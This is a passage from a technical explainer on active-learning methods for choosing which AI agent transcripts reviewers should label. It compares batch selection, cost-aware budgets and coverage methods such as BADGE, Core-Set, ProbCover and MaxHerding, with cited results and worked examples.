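**Gradient embeddings.** BADGE, which Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, combines uncertainty and diversity in one vector per transcript. It treats the classifier's most likely label for each transcript as correct and calculates the gradient, which is how training on that label would change the last layer. For a pass/fail classifier, the gradient's length is proportional to the length of the transcript's embedding times 1 minus the probability of the predicted label. If two transcripts have equally long embeddings, one with a prediction at 0.99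 gets a vector one-fiftieth as long as one at 0.5.

BADGE then selects the batch by *k-means++ seeding*, a procedure for choosing starting points in clustering. It picks the first vector at random and each later one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest vector already chosen. A vector twice as far away is therefore four times as likely to be picked, and an exact copy of a chosen transcript has distance zero and can't be picked. Confident predictions all have short vectors close to one another, so the batch will contain few of them. BADGE may still select two near-copies if their predicted labels differ, because the gradient changes direction with the predicted label. For example, near-copies with failure probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 have almost opposite vectors.

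Choosing a batch of 40 from 10,000 transcripts takes about 400,000 distance calculations. Ash and colleagues tested 33 combinations of dataset, network and batch size, and BADGE had the best overall performance. Choosing the examples with the smallest margins did equally well with batches of 100 or 1,000 but fell behind with batches of 10,000, where avoiding redundancy mattered more.

**Sampling by score.** An even simpler method is to draw transcripts at random, with probability proportional to the score. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* (Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) first raises each score to a power β, which is 1 by default. With β = 0 the draw is uniform, and with a very large β it becomes the top-*k* rule. In code, the developer adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each score and takes the 40 highest results.

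Sampling avoids copies only by chance. If two copies score 0.6 bits each and an unrelated transcript scores 0.4, sampling a pair selects both copies 45% of the time. The expected joint information of a sampled pair is 0.82 bits, compared with 0.6 for the top two and 1.0 for the greedy pair. In tests on a pool with four versions of each digit image, sampling with BALD scores clearly beat the top-*k* rule and did nearly as well as BatchBALD.

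The main attraction is speed. Kirsch and colleagues timed the selection step on 10,000 items with ten classes, leaving out the time for training:

| Batch size | Top-*k* | Sampling by score | BADGE | BatchBALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 9 s | 9 min |
| 100 | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 82 s | 1.5 h |
| 500 | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 7 min | 8.3 h |

For 40 transcripts that take reviewers more than 13 hours to read, a minute and a half of computing is hardly a cost.

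**A similarity threshold.** The developer can also go down the ranking and skip any transcript whose embedding is too similar to one already in the batch. If the developer has to examine 1,000 transcripts to fill the batch, this takes fewer than 40,000 comparisons. The threshold is hard to choose because two runs may match for 70 steps and differ only in the last one, where one agent saves a file and the other deletes it. Their embeddings could be almost identical even though one run passes and the other fails. A reviewer can check for this by reading a few pairs just above the threshold before the filter discards anything.

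**Partial-batch label sampling.** Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, imitate one-at-a-time selection by making up the missing labels. With their default of ten sets of labels, it works as follows:

1. Fit a probabilistic classifier to the real labels.
2. Draw ten sets of made-up labels for the pool from that classifier, and make ten copies of the classifier, one per set.
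3. Calculate every transcript's EPIG score under each copy, and add the transcript with the highest average to the batch.
4. Update each copy as if its made-up label for that transcript were real.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the batch is full, then throw away the made-up labels and send the batch to reviewers.

After step 4, each copy's predictions are fairly certain for anything that closely resembles the chosen transcript, so near-duplicates get low scores. The method only has to estimate the joint probability of two labels, the candidate's and the target's, rather than of all 40. It takes as much compute as ordinary EPIG selection multiplied by the batch size and the number of label sets, which is a factor of 400 for a batch of 40 with 10 label sets. This is practical if the classifier is small and uses fixed embeddings. A variant that uses only one set, made up of the most likely labels,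 takes less compute.

Hu and Mussmann tested the method on 11 tabular, text and image datasets with three budgets. It improved final accuracy over top-*k* EPIG by 1.54 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 2.62. Averaging their published accuracies for one of the budgets (100 random labels followed by ten batches of 20) gives this comparison:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
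| Random | 79.9% |
| BALD, top 20 | 78.9% |
| BALD, sampling by score | 80.7% |
| BADGE | 80.6% |
| EPIG, top 20 | 82.4% |
| EPIG, sampling by score | 80.1% |
| EPIG, partial-batch label sampling | 83.5% |
| Least confidence, top 20 | 83.4% |

Sampling helped BALD but hurt EPIG here, although Kirsch and colleagues saw no reason to keep using top-*k* selection. Hu and Mussmann suggest that the right amount of randomness depends on how strongly the high-scoring items are related, which varies between datasets. BatchBALD was too slow for batches of 20. With batches of ten, it averaged 77.0%, better than top-*k* BALD (75.7%) but no better than random selection (77.3%).

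The last row of the table weakens the case for all the batch methods. Taking the 20 least confident predictions, with no protection against copies, did almost as well as partial-batch label sampling, with an average difference of 0.1 points across all three budgets. This is probably because standard benchmarks contain few duplicates. Kirsch and colleagues note that benchmark creators remove redundant data, which is very common in industry. A pool with fifty attempts at each task is more like the repeated digits, where ignoring copies hurt performance. Hu and Mussmann did not test the similarity filter, which may provide much of the batch methods' benefit in such a pool with very little extra computation.

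A developer can also combine methods. Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cleaning the Pool* that the best method changes between datasets and even between rounds of one project, and that a poor choice can do worse than random selection. Their system, REFINE, runs several methods on random samples of the pool and keeps every item that at least one method selects. It filters the pool this way five times, then picks a batch that represents the remaining items. The paper reports that REFINE did better than any of the individual methods on six image datasets, but each method has to run 50 times per batch.

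### A budget in minutes

So far every review has cost the same. In practice a long transcript can take several times as long as a short one, so the developer should compare information per minute. Suppose a 30-minute transcript carries 0.9 bits and two unrelated 15-minute transcripts carry 0.6 bits each. The long one has the highest score. But it yields 0.03 bits per minute against 0.04 for the short ones, and in the same half hour the two short ones yield 1.2 bits. If the short ones are copies of each other, they yield only 0.6 bits together and the long transcript is the better use of the time. The algorithm must therefore recalculate gains after every choice:

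gain per minute = (joint information with the new transcript − joint information without it) ÷ minutes to review it

Parsaee, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data*, apply a rule of this kind to medical records where follow-up costs differ between patients. They report lower prediction errors than eight other methods produced. But they assigned the costs at random, so a record's cost was unrelated to how informative it was. In agent transcripts the two are probably related, because longer runs have more steps that can go wrong.

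Their printed algorithm also divides the joint information of the whole batch by the new item's cost, rather than only the gain. The two versions make the same choice when costs are equal, but can differ when they aren't. Suppose the batch already holds 5 bits. A ten-minute transcript that adds 1 bit scores 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6, while a five-minute transcript that adds 0.01 bits scores 5.01 ÷ 5 = 1.0, so the algorithm chooses the transcript that adds almost no information.

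Even the correct ratio can fail badly. Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes. A two-minute transcript carries 0.05 bits, or 0.025 per minute, and a 60-minute transcript carries 1 bit, or 0.017 per minute. The greedy rule takes the short one first, which leaves too little time for the long one, so the reviewer learns 0.05 bits instead of 1. Parsaee and colleagues take the 63% guarantee from a slower algorithm that theirs simplifies, and it doesn't hold for the greedy rule. A simple safeguard is to compare the greedy batch with the best single transcript that fits the budget and use whichever is worth more. This guarantees at least half of 63%, or about 32%, of the best possible value. The problem is much smaller with a budget of 67 hours than with one hour, because the unused time is shorter than a single long review.

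Errors in the estimated minutes matter too, especially for very short transcripts. A crashed run that takes one minute to read and carries 0.05 bits yields 0.05 bits per minute of reading, compared with 0.04 for the 15-minute transcripts. If opening the file and recording the verdict adds three minutes per transcript, the crashed run yields only 0.0125 bits per minute, compared with 0.033 for the others.

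### How large a batch should be

Items in the same batch are chosen before any of their labels are known, so larger batches usually need more labels for the same result. In the sorted line of 1,000 transcripts with one unknown cut-off, a batch of three labels divides the possible positions into four parts, so each round leaves a quarter of them instead of the half left by a single label. Two labels chosen one after the other would also leave a quarter, but would take two rounds.

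| Labels per round | Rounds | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

If labels come back the next day, a developer in a hurry may prefer 62 labels in two days to 10 labels in ten days.

In experiments, how much accuracy is lost by choosing in batches depends on how the method builds the batch. On the digit images, accuracy with top-*k* BALD dropped substantially as the batch grew from 1 to 40. BatchBALD did as well with batches of ten as with batches of five, and only slightly worse with 40. Hu and Mussmann compared batches of 20 with choosing one example at a time on three datasets, and with partial-batch label sampling the batches mostly did as well.

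Large batches do the most harm early on, when each label changes the classifier a lot. Kirsch and colleagues ranked a pool of digit images once and took images in that order without updating the scores. When the classifier started with 20 labels, the old ranking worked as well as fresh scores for about 20 images and then fell behind. The ranking stayed good for 50 images when the classifier started with 120 labels. They suggest small batches at first and larger ones later, though they did not test such a schedule. In the running example, the developer could follow the 40 random transcripts with batches of 10, 20, 40 and 90 instead of four batches of 40. Both plans use 200 reviews and the same number of refits.

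Despite this loss, batching saves time. The 160 chosen transcripts take about 67 hours to read at 25 minutes each. If the method waits for each label before choosing the next transcript, only one reviewer can work at a time, and the project takes all 67 hours. With ten reviewers and batches of 40, each person reads four transcripts per round, and the four rounds take under seven hours. The developer pays for the same total reviewing time either way.

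Batches also reduce the number of retraining runs from 160 to four. This hardly matters for a small classifier on fixed embeddings. If the developer is fine-tuning a large reward model and each run takes two hours, batching saves 312 hours of computing.

Instead of working in rounds, reviewers can get a new transcript whenever they finish one. The method treats the transcripts that others are still reading as a partial batch and chooses one more to add. Reviewers don't have to wait for each other, and the classifier can use each label soon after it arrives. However, reviewers finish short transcripts first, so too few of the early labels will be for long ones.

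## Covering the pool: k-center, set cover and maximum coverage

A batch without near-duplicates can still miss most of the pool. Forty browsing transcripts may all differ from one another, but the developer would learn nothing from them about coding runs. Coverage methods choose the batch so that most of the unread transcripts are close to one that a reviewer has read. These methods need only embeddings, so the developer can use them before collecting any labels.

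### Three covering problems

Choose a radius *r*. The neighbourhood of a transcript is every transcript whose embedding lies within *r* of its own, including the transcript itself, and reviewing a transcript *covers* its neighbourhood. This leads to three different problems:

| Problem | Given | Find |
|---|---|---|
| Set cover | a radius *r* | the fewest transcripts whose neighbourhoods contain the whole pool |
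| k-center | a number *k* | the *k* transcripts that cover the whole pool with the smallest radius |
| Maximum coverage | *r* and *k* | the *k* transcripts whose neighbourhoods contain the most transcripts |

In symbols, k-center looks for the set *S* of *k* transcripts with the smallest value of

max over all transcripts *x* of [min over *s* in *S* of distance(*x*, *s*)]

Solving set cover gives the fewest reviews needed to cover the whole pool. If that number is 1,500, the solution doesn't show which transcripts to choose when the developer can review only 200. The k-center problem works with a fixed number of reviews, but its radius must be large enough to reach the strangest transcript in the pool. Maximum coverage can leave strange transcripts uncovered, so it usually suits a small, fixed number of reviews best.

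No known algorithm quickly finds the best answer to any of these problems on every large pool, so most methods are greedy. In a small example, the pool has 12 transcripts and reviewers can read two. Reviewing transcript 1 covers neighbourhood A (transcripts 1 to 6), reviewing transcript 12 covers B (7 to 12), and reviewing transcript 4 covers C (1 to 4 and 7 to 9). No other transcript covers more than three.

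| Neighbourhood | Newly covered by the first pick | Newly covered after C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 7 | – |

The greedy rule picks C and then B, which together cover 10 transcripts and miss 5 and 6. The best pair, A and B, covers all 12. Coverage has diminishing returns, so the guarantee for greedy batches applies here too. With two picks, the greedy rule always covers at least 75% as many transcripts as the best pair, which here means at least nine. To cover all 12, the greedy rule needs three reviews, although A and B alone would be enough.

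### Core-Set and the farthest-point rule

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, treated choosing images to label as a k-center problem. Their method, Core-Set, starts with a greedy rule:

1. For every unlabelled item, find the distance to the nearest labelled item.
2. Add the item with the largest distance to the batch.
3. Treat that item as labelled and update the distances.
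4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch is full.

The resulting radius is at most twice the smallest possible one. To see why, suppose the best *k* transcripts cover the pool with radius *R*, but after *k* greedy picks some transcript is still more than 2*R* from all of them. The greedy rule always takes the farthest transcript, so the *k* picks must also be more than 2*R* from one another, which makes *k* + 1 transcripts that are all more than 2*R* apart. But the best solution puts every transcript within *R* of one of *k* centres, so two of the *k* + 1 must share a centre and are at most 2*R* apart, which is a contradiction.

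Sener and Savarese justify using k-center with a bound on the model's average loss over the whole pool. With probability at least 1 − γ, the loss is at most

δ × (λ₁ + λ₂*LC*) + √(*L*² ln(1/γ) ÷ 2*n*)

Here δ is the largest distance from any item to its nearest labeled item, *L* is the largest possible loss, *C* is the number of classes and *n* is the size of the pool. λ₁ limits how fast the loss can change with distance, and λ₂ does the same for the true class probabilities. With 10,000 transcripts, *L* = 1 and γ = 0.05, the second term is only 0.012, so δ matters most. The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, so a new label improves the bound only if it reduces δ.

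The bound depends on three strong assumptions. The outputs in the pool must be sampled independently at random, so fifty attempts at the same task do not qualify. The model must fit every label perfectly, including reviewers' mistakes, which Sener and Savarese concede is not entirely realistic. Labels must also change gradually across the embedding.

The bound may be very loose even if these assumptions hold, because λ₁ can grow exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer can double a difference between inputs, 16 layers can multiply it by 65,536. Sener and Savarese reply that one can reduce λ₁ by shrinking the network's weights, without changing any predicted label. But smaller weights also make the predicted probabilities more equal, so the training loss would no longer be zero.

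The farthest-point rule also picks outliers, because they are far from everything else. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 transcripts are corrupted files, each at a distance of 5 from every other transcript, and ordinary transcripts are at most 3 apart. Once reviewers have labelled one ordinary transcript, the next 40 picks will all be corrupted files. Those 40 picks represent 0.4% of the pool. If ordinary transcripts have about 50 close neighbours each, 40 typical ones could cover 2,000 transcripts, or 20%.

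Sener and Savarese knew about this weakness. Their full method improves on the greedy answer with an integer program, which is exact but slower and is allowed to leave a few items uncovered. They set the limit at one item in 10,000, which would exclude only one of the 40 corrupted files. Choosing 5,000 images this way took about six minutes, compared with under two for the greedy rule, and gave a small but significant gain in accuracy.

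### ProbCover: fixing the radius

ProbCover, which Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, introduced for very small budgets, solves maximum coverage instead. It works as follows:

1. Compute an embedding for every item with a *self-supervised* network, one that learns from unlabelled data.
2. Build a graph with an arrow from each item to every item within radius δ.
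3. Delete all arrows that point to items already covered by a label.
4. Pick the item with the most outgoing arrows.
5. Delete all arrows that point to the items it covers, and return to step 4 until the batch is full.

A corrupted file with no neighbours has only one arrow, to itself, so ProbCover picks it last. Step 5 also ensures that neighbours already covered don't count towards the next pick. In the 12-transcript example, transcript 1 starts with six arrows and has two left after the first pick.

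The justification uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each item the label of the closest labelled item. Yehuda and colleagues call an item's neighbourhood *pure* if everything in it has the same true label as the item, and *purity* is the share of items with pure neighbourhoods. They prove that

error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

The proof counts every uncovered item as an error. If the classifier gets a covered item wrong, the nearest labelled item is within δ and has a different label, so the neighbourhood can't be pure.

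Choosing the radius is a trade-off between the two terms, as these invented figures illustrate:

| Radius | Coverage | Purity | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 15% | 99% | 86% |
| Medium | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| Large | 98% | 30% | 72% |

If the radius is too small, each review covers little more than the transcript being reviewed, and 200 reviews cover about 2% of the pool. The greedy rule then either chooses almost arbitrarily or selects from the largest groups of near-copies. If the radius is too large, the first transcript may cover nearly everything. Later picks then add almost nothing, and the covered transcripts include both passes and failures.

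Measuring purity requires labels, which the developer doesn't yet have. Yehuda and colleagues therefore divide the embeddings into as many clusters as there are classes, use each point's cluster as its label, and choose the largest radius that keeps at least 95% of neighbourhoods pure.

For agent transcripts, this substitute could be badly wrong. With two labels, the procedure makes two clusters, which might well separate browsing tasks from coding tasks. A purity of 95% would then show that close transcripts involve the same kind of task, but not that they have the same pass or fail outcome.

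The clusters cause problems on images too. *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (Bae, Noh and Sutherland, 2024) found that ProbCover's accuracy depended heavily on the radius, and that the 95% rule often gave a poor radius. With this rule, ProbCover was the best method on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, but it did significantly worse than the leading alternatives on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

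### MaxHerding: coverage by degrees

Part of the problem is that ProbCover treats coverage as all or nothing. A transcript at 0.99 times the radius counts in full, and one at 1.01 times the radius doesn't count at all. MaxHerding, the method that Bae and colleagues propose, replaces the sharp edge with a similarity that fades with distance *d*:

similarity = exp(−*d*² ÷ 2σ²)

The coverage of a batch is then the average similarity between each transcript in the pool and its nearest labelled transcript. With σ = 1, a transcript whose nearest label is at distance 1.5 counts as 0.32 covered. A new label at distance 0.5 raises that to 0.88, a gain of 0.56. MaxHerding adds up these gains over the pool for each candidate and picks the one with the largest total.

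MaxHerding and ProbCover choose differently in a small example with two groups, one holding 80% of the items and the other 20%. Both first pick an item near the middle of the large group. ProbCover's second pick is also in the large group, just outside the radius of the first pick, where many items are still uncovered. MaxHerding already counts those items as partly covered, so its second pick is in the middle of the small group.

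Changing σ on CIFAR-10 made almost no difference to accuracy, and Bae and colleagues used σ = 1 throughout. That default is meant for embeddings scaled to length 1. If all the transcripts lie close together in such an embedding, their similarities will all be high, and a smaller σ may be needed.

MaxHerding beat the other methods on most of the image sets tested. TypiClust, a clustering method that usually came close, took three to four times as long as MaxHerding to choose a batch. The pool of 10,000 transcripts has about 50 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can easily compare.

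### Adding uncertainty

Coverage alone keeps spending reviews on large groups even when the classifier already predicts them well. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, give each transcript a weight according to how uncertain the classifier is about it:

uncertainty coverage = average over the pool of [uncertainty of *x* × similarity of *x* to its nearest labelled transcript]

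Suppose one group has 50 transcripts with an uncertainty of 0.1 each, another has 10 with an uncertainty of 0.9 each, and reviewing one transcript covers its whole group. Under coverage alone, the first pick would come from the larger group. Under uncertainty coverage, it would come from the smaller group, which scores 10 × 0.9 = 9 compared with 50 × 0.1 = 5. An isolated transcript with an uncertainty of 1 would score only 1.

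Two adjustments shift the method from coverage towards uncertainty as labels accumulate. The first recalibrates the classifier by dividing its raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. The method chooses the temperature that gives the best calibration on held-out labels. With few labels, the temperature is usually high, which makes the classifier's uncertainty about equal for every output, so coverage determines the selection. With more labels, the temperature falls and differences in uncertainty start to affect the selection.

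The second adjustment sets σ to the smallest distance between any two labelled items. As labels fill the space, σ shrinks and each item covers less of its surroundings. In the limit, an item covers only itself, and the method becomes plain uncertainty sampling.

Both adjustments matter. On CIFAR-10, the version with fixed settings did slightly worse than MaxHerding when there were few labels and worse than margin sampling when there were many. The version with both adjustments beat both methods at every budget.

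Agent transcripts could cause problems for both. Suppose the pool consists of 50 attempts at each of 200 tasks, and attempts at the same task are near-copies. A random first set of 40 has about a 98% chance of including two attempts at the same task. If it does, σ would start close to zero, and the method would become uncertainty sampling when its uncertainty estimates are worst. The developer can avoid this by ignoring near-copies when setting σ. Calibration is harder to fix, because with a failure rate of 3%, those 40 labels will include only about one failure.

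### Few labels and many labels

Researchers call a budget *low* if typical items are the most useful ones to label and *high* if uncertain items are. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, explain the switch with a simple model. An easy region holds 80% of the items and a hard region holds 20%. With *m*₁ labels in the easy region and *m*₂ in the hard one, the total error is

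0.8 × e^(−*m*₁) + 0.2 × e^(−0.1*m*₂)

At the start, one more label reduces error at a rate of 0.8 in the easy region and 0.02 in the hard region. But the easy region soon has little error left to remove. If the labels so far were chosen at random, the hard region becomes the better choice after about 4.7 labels. That number doesn't carry over to real tasks, but Hacohen and colleagues prove that a similar switch occurs for a broad class of learning curves.

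TypiClust, a method from Hacohen and colleagues, divides the embeddings into as many clusters as there are existing labels and new picks combined. From each of the largest clusters without a label, it picks the item with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours. With ten labels chosen this way on CIFAR-10, a classifier that also learned from the unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy, which they describe as a 39.4% improvement over random selection.

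Ten random images from ten equally common classes include only 6.5 of the classes on average, which puts random selection at a large disadvantage. This explains only part of TypiClust's advantage, because TypiClust also beat random samples with equal numbers from every class.

When a model has seen few labeled examples, uncertainty sampling fails partly because hard examples are poor training data, not only because the model's uncertainty estimates are poor. Hacohen and colleagues trained a network on all the CIFAR-10 labels and used its margins to select images for a second network, which started with ten labels and received ten more at a time. Selecting the images with the smallest margins gave even worse results than ordinary uncertainty sampling.

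With larger budgets the order reverses. Yehuda and colleagues compared ProbCover and Core-Set on CIFAR-10 at three budgets. ProbCover was better with 100 labels. When they added 1,000 chosen labels to 1,000 random ones, only ProbCover clearly beat random selection. When they added 5,000 chosen labels to 5,000 random ones, Core-Set beat random selection and ProbCover was the least effective. In the MaxHerding experiments, also on CIFAR-10, coverage was still ahead with 100 labels per round, although margin sampling caught up by the end. With 1,000 labels per round, margin and entropy sampling did best.

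Bae and colleagues report the average difference from random selection, in percentage points of accuracy, for five sets of images:

| Method | Budget | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | DomainNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Low | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Core-Set | Low | −2.7 | −4.5 | −1.4 | −3.5 | −6.6 |
| MaxHerding | Low | +5.0 | +4.1 | +2.1 | +6.2 | +10.6 |
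| Uncertainty herding | Low | +5.5 | +5.5 | +3.1 | +7.4 | +11.2 |
| Margin | High | +2.5 | +1.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Core-Set | High | −10 | −9.6 | −5.5 | −2.7 | −12 |
| MaxHerding | High | +0.1 | −2.2 | −1.5 | +1.0 | −1.2 |
| Uncertainty herding | High | +3.0 | +2.1 | +0.8 | +2.3 | +2.0 |

Coverage helps most when labels are few. Using uncertainty sampling too early does little harm here, and on DomainNet and ImageNet, with pre-trained networks, margin sampling beat random selection even with few labels. Many developers now start from pre-trained networks too.

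Core-Set's results are harder to explain. It did worse than random selection in every column at both budgets. Sener and Savarese, however, had found it better than random selection and every other method they tried on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number digits. Yehuda and colleagues also found that it did better than random selection at their largest budget. The later comparison used only the greedy rule and a different network, which may explain part of the gap. Based on these results, a developer would have little reason to choose Core-Set.

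Nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance whether a budget is low or high. Bae and colleagues set the boundaries for this table by hand. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes a test called SelectAL, which retrains the model several times to see which kind of item helps more. When Bae and colleagues tried to reproduce it, they got very inconsistent results. SelectAL also needs labels for validation, which are scarce when the budget is small.

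The number of labels per class roughly indicates whether a budget is low. Hacohen and colleagues mostly studied rounds with one to ten labels per class. At a failure rate of 3%, a random 200 outputs contain about six failures, so the developer's budget of 200 reviews is probably low for learning what failures look like, even with only two possible labels.

These results all come from images. Bae and colleagues also tested object detection, in which a model finds and names the objects in a photograph. With 200 labelled photographs, MaxHerding scored 5.6 on a 100-point scale and random selection scored 4.4. With 1,000, MaxHerding scored 34.9 and random selection scored 33.4, while Core-Set and TypiClust both scored slightly below random. Bae and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, as far as they knew, researchers had not studied low-budget selection well on tasks other than image classification.

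The closest evidence from text comes from translation experiments by Flores and colleagues, in which the diversity of the training set made little difference. But they fine-tuned whole translation models. Coverage may still help a small classifier that works on fixed embeddings of transcripts, a setup closer to that of the image experiments.

### When neighbours have different labels

All these methods depend on close items usually having the same label. Yehuda and colleagues tested this by running ProbCover on raw pixel colours instead of the learned embedding. Accuracy dropped significantly, because photographs with similar colours can show different things. Using a network trained on other images to embed CIFAR-100 did less damage in Bae and colleagues' MaxHerding experiments. Accuracy fell for all methods, but MaxHerding generally remained the best.

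The assumption is much less safe for transcripts. An embedding may mostly capture the topic of the task, while the verdict depends on one step near the end. In the pool with 50 attempts at each of 200 tasks, suppose each attempt has a 3% chance of failing regardless of the task. If the developer reviews one attempt per task, the 200 reviews cover the entire pool but find only about six failures, the same as a random sample of 200 would.

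The nearest-neighbour classifier then gives every attempt at a task the same verdict as the one that was reviewed. In each of the six tasks whose reviewed attempt failed, it marks the other 49 attempts as failures, although about 48 of them pass. Its overall error is about 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8%. Predicting "passes" for every attempt needs no labels and has an error of 3%. In this pool, the classifier therefore has nearly twice the error of that baseline, despite full coverage.

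Coverage can also do worse than random if failures are unusual as well as rare. ProbCover and TypiClust select from dense areas, so they may miss a small group of strange failures. Bae and colleagues tested this on versions of the image sets in which the rarest class had only 2% as many images as the most common one. ProbCover's accuracy on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet versions sometimes fell as it received more labels. Core-Set, which tends to select isolated items, generally beat random selection on these unbalanced sets.

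The developer can check the assumption with a few reviews, starting from known failures. If a random sample has found six, reviewers can read the five nearest transcripts to each, leaving out other attempts at the same task because a hard task alone can produce many failures close together. At a 3% failure rate, about one of those 30 transcripts should fail if the embedding is unrelated to failure. If ten fail, the embedding does capture something about failure, and coverage is more likely to be worth the effort. Counting how often neighbours agree isn't enough, because at the same 3% rate two unrelated transcripts have the same label 94% of the time.

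## Labelling regions instead of single items

When similar transcripts can have different outcomes, copying one transcript's label to its neighbours produces many errors. The developer can instead change the unit of review to a group of similar transcripts or a few steps of a long one. Researchers use the word "region" for four approaches that have little else in common:

| Approach | What the reviewer does | What the developer gets |
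|---|---|---|
| Sampling a neighbourhood | Labels random transcripts from a group | One label for the whole group |
| Region query | Answers whether every transcript in a group passes | Labels for the whole group, or a reason to divide it |
| Splitting the input space | Labels single transcripts | A separate classifier for each part |
| Labelling part of an item | Labels a few steps of one transcript | A label for those steps only |

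### Sampling a neighbourhood

Suppose reviewers label 20 random transcripts from a cluster of 500 and all 20 pass. If the developer records all 500 as passes, each review yields 25 labels. But the cluster's failure rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, because at that rate 20 random transcripts would all pass about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). About 70 failures would then be recorded as passes. Even if the cluster fails at the same 3% rate as the whole pool, there is a 54% chance that all 20 sampled transcripts pass, in which case the developer would record 15 failures as passes.

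Dasgupta and Freund (2023), in *Active learning using region-based sampling*, describe a more careful method that uses overlapping neighbourhoods of many sizes. In the running example it works roughly as follows:

1. Reviewers label a random sample from each of the largest neighbourhoods, which hold at least half the pool.
2. The method marks each neighbourhood as mostly passes, mostly failures or neither.
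3. Each transcript takes its label from the smallest neighbourhoods around it that already have a mark. If some of these are mostly passes and others mostly failures, the transcript is a "known unknown".
4. Reviewers label more transcripts from smaller neighbourhoods that contain known unknowns, each level being about half the size of the one before.
5. For every label in step 4, reviewers also label one transcript from the pool at random.

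The overlaps help when a neighbourhood has equal numbers of passes and failures. Either every transcript in it is ambiguous, in which case more labels won't help, or it contains one group that passes and another that fails. In the second case, some smaller or overlapping neighbourhoods will have clear majorities that conflict, and the method concentrates its labels there.

The random labels in step 5 help guard against small groups of exceptions. Suppose browsing runs mostly pass, but 40 of them involve a login form and nearly all of those fail. The larger neighbourhoods all look like passes, so nothing directs reviewers to the 40. Even if half of the 200 reviews are random, there is a 67% chance that none of those 100 includes a login run.

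Overlapping neighbourhoods could also waste reviews by sampling the same area repeatedly. To avoid this, Dasgupta and Freund give every item a fixed random number between 0 and 1. Reviewers label the items in each neighbourhood with numbers up to a cutoff, so each sample is still random. If each neighbourhood needs about 20 labels, the cutoff is 0.04 for a neighbourhood of 500 transcripts and 0.08 for one of 250. If the two share 200 transcripts, about eight labels from the first also count towards the second, which then needs about 12 more.

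The number of labels needed depends on the margin γ, the share of passes minus the share of failures. It grows in proportion to 1/γ², so a 55–45 majority takes 25 times as many labels as a 75–25 one. To guarantee that the marks on all *N* neighbourhoods are right with probability 1 − δ, Dasgupta and Freund require a sample from each of at least

(192 ÷ γ²) × ln(4*N* ÷ δ)

With 1,000 neighbourhoods, a 75–25 majority and δ = 0.05, that is about 8,700 labels per neighbourhood, or most of the pool. Such constants are usually much larger than necessary, but with them the proof gives no guarantee for 200 reviews.

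If items are sorted on a line and failures become steadily more likely from one end to the other, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the pool size. The saving shrinks quickly in higher dimensions. Under favourable conditions, the error after *m* labels falls as 1/*m*^(1/(*d* − 1)) in *d* dimensions, compared with 1/*m*^(1/*d*) when labelling items at random. In ten dimensions, halving the error would take 512 times as many labels instead of 1,024. Embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions.

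*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* applies a related idea to embeddings of queries that arrive one at a time. Each class has a region, which is the smallest convex shape (the convex hull) containing all the queries that an expert has put in that class. The system calls the expert when a new query falls outside these regions. The method is meant for streams whose length is at least exponential in the number of dimensions. If that means 2^*d* queries for *d* dimensions, 30 dimensions would require about a billion queries.

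Even with enough labels, a neighbourhood's majority label is a poor guide to rare failures. A group in which 97% of transcripts pass is correctly labelled "mostly passes", but that label hides the 3% that fail unless they form a separate, smaller group that reviewers happen to sample.

### Asking about a whole region

A reviewer could instead answer a question about the whole group, such as "Do all of these transcripts pass?" Suppose exactly one of 1,024 transcripts fails. The developer asks about the first 512. If the answer is no, the failure is among them; otherwise it is in the other half. The next question covers 256 transcripts, the one after that covers 128, and after ten questions only one transcript is left.

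But a reviewer who can answer only by reading the transcripts must read 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 of them. At 20 to 30 minutes each, the ten questions would take 341 to 512 hours. In practice the reviewer would stop on reaching the failure, after about 512 transcripts on average. Reading the pool in random order takes about as many, so halving reduces the number of questions but not the amount of reading.

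Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos (2024), in *Active Learning with Simple Questions*, study how many *region queries* are enough to label a whole pool. A region query asks the reviewer whether every item in a region has a given label. They prove that on the order of *d* log *n* queries can label *n* items perfectly, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class of classifiers. No other kind of yes/no question can do better in general.

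Region queries help most where ordinary active learning fails, such as when a short interval of failures could lie between any two labelled passes. A single query can rule out failures in the whole gap. To find the ends of an interval, the method starts at one end of the line and uses repeated halving to find the longest run of passes, then the longest run of failures that follows. With 1,024 transcripts and one interval, this takes about 20 questions.

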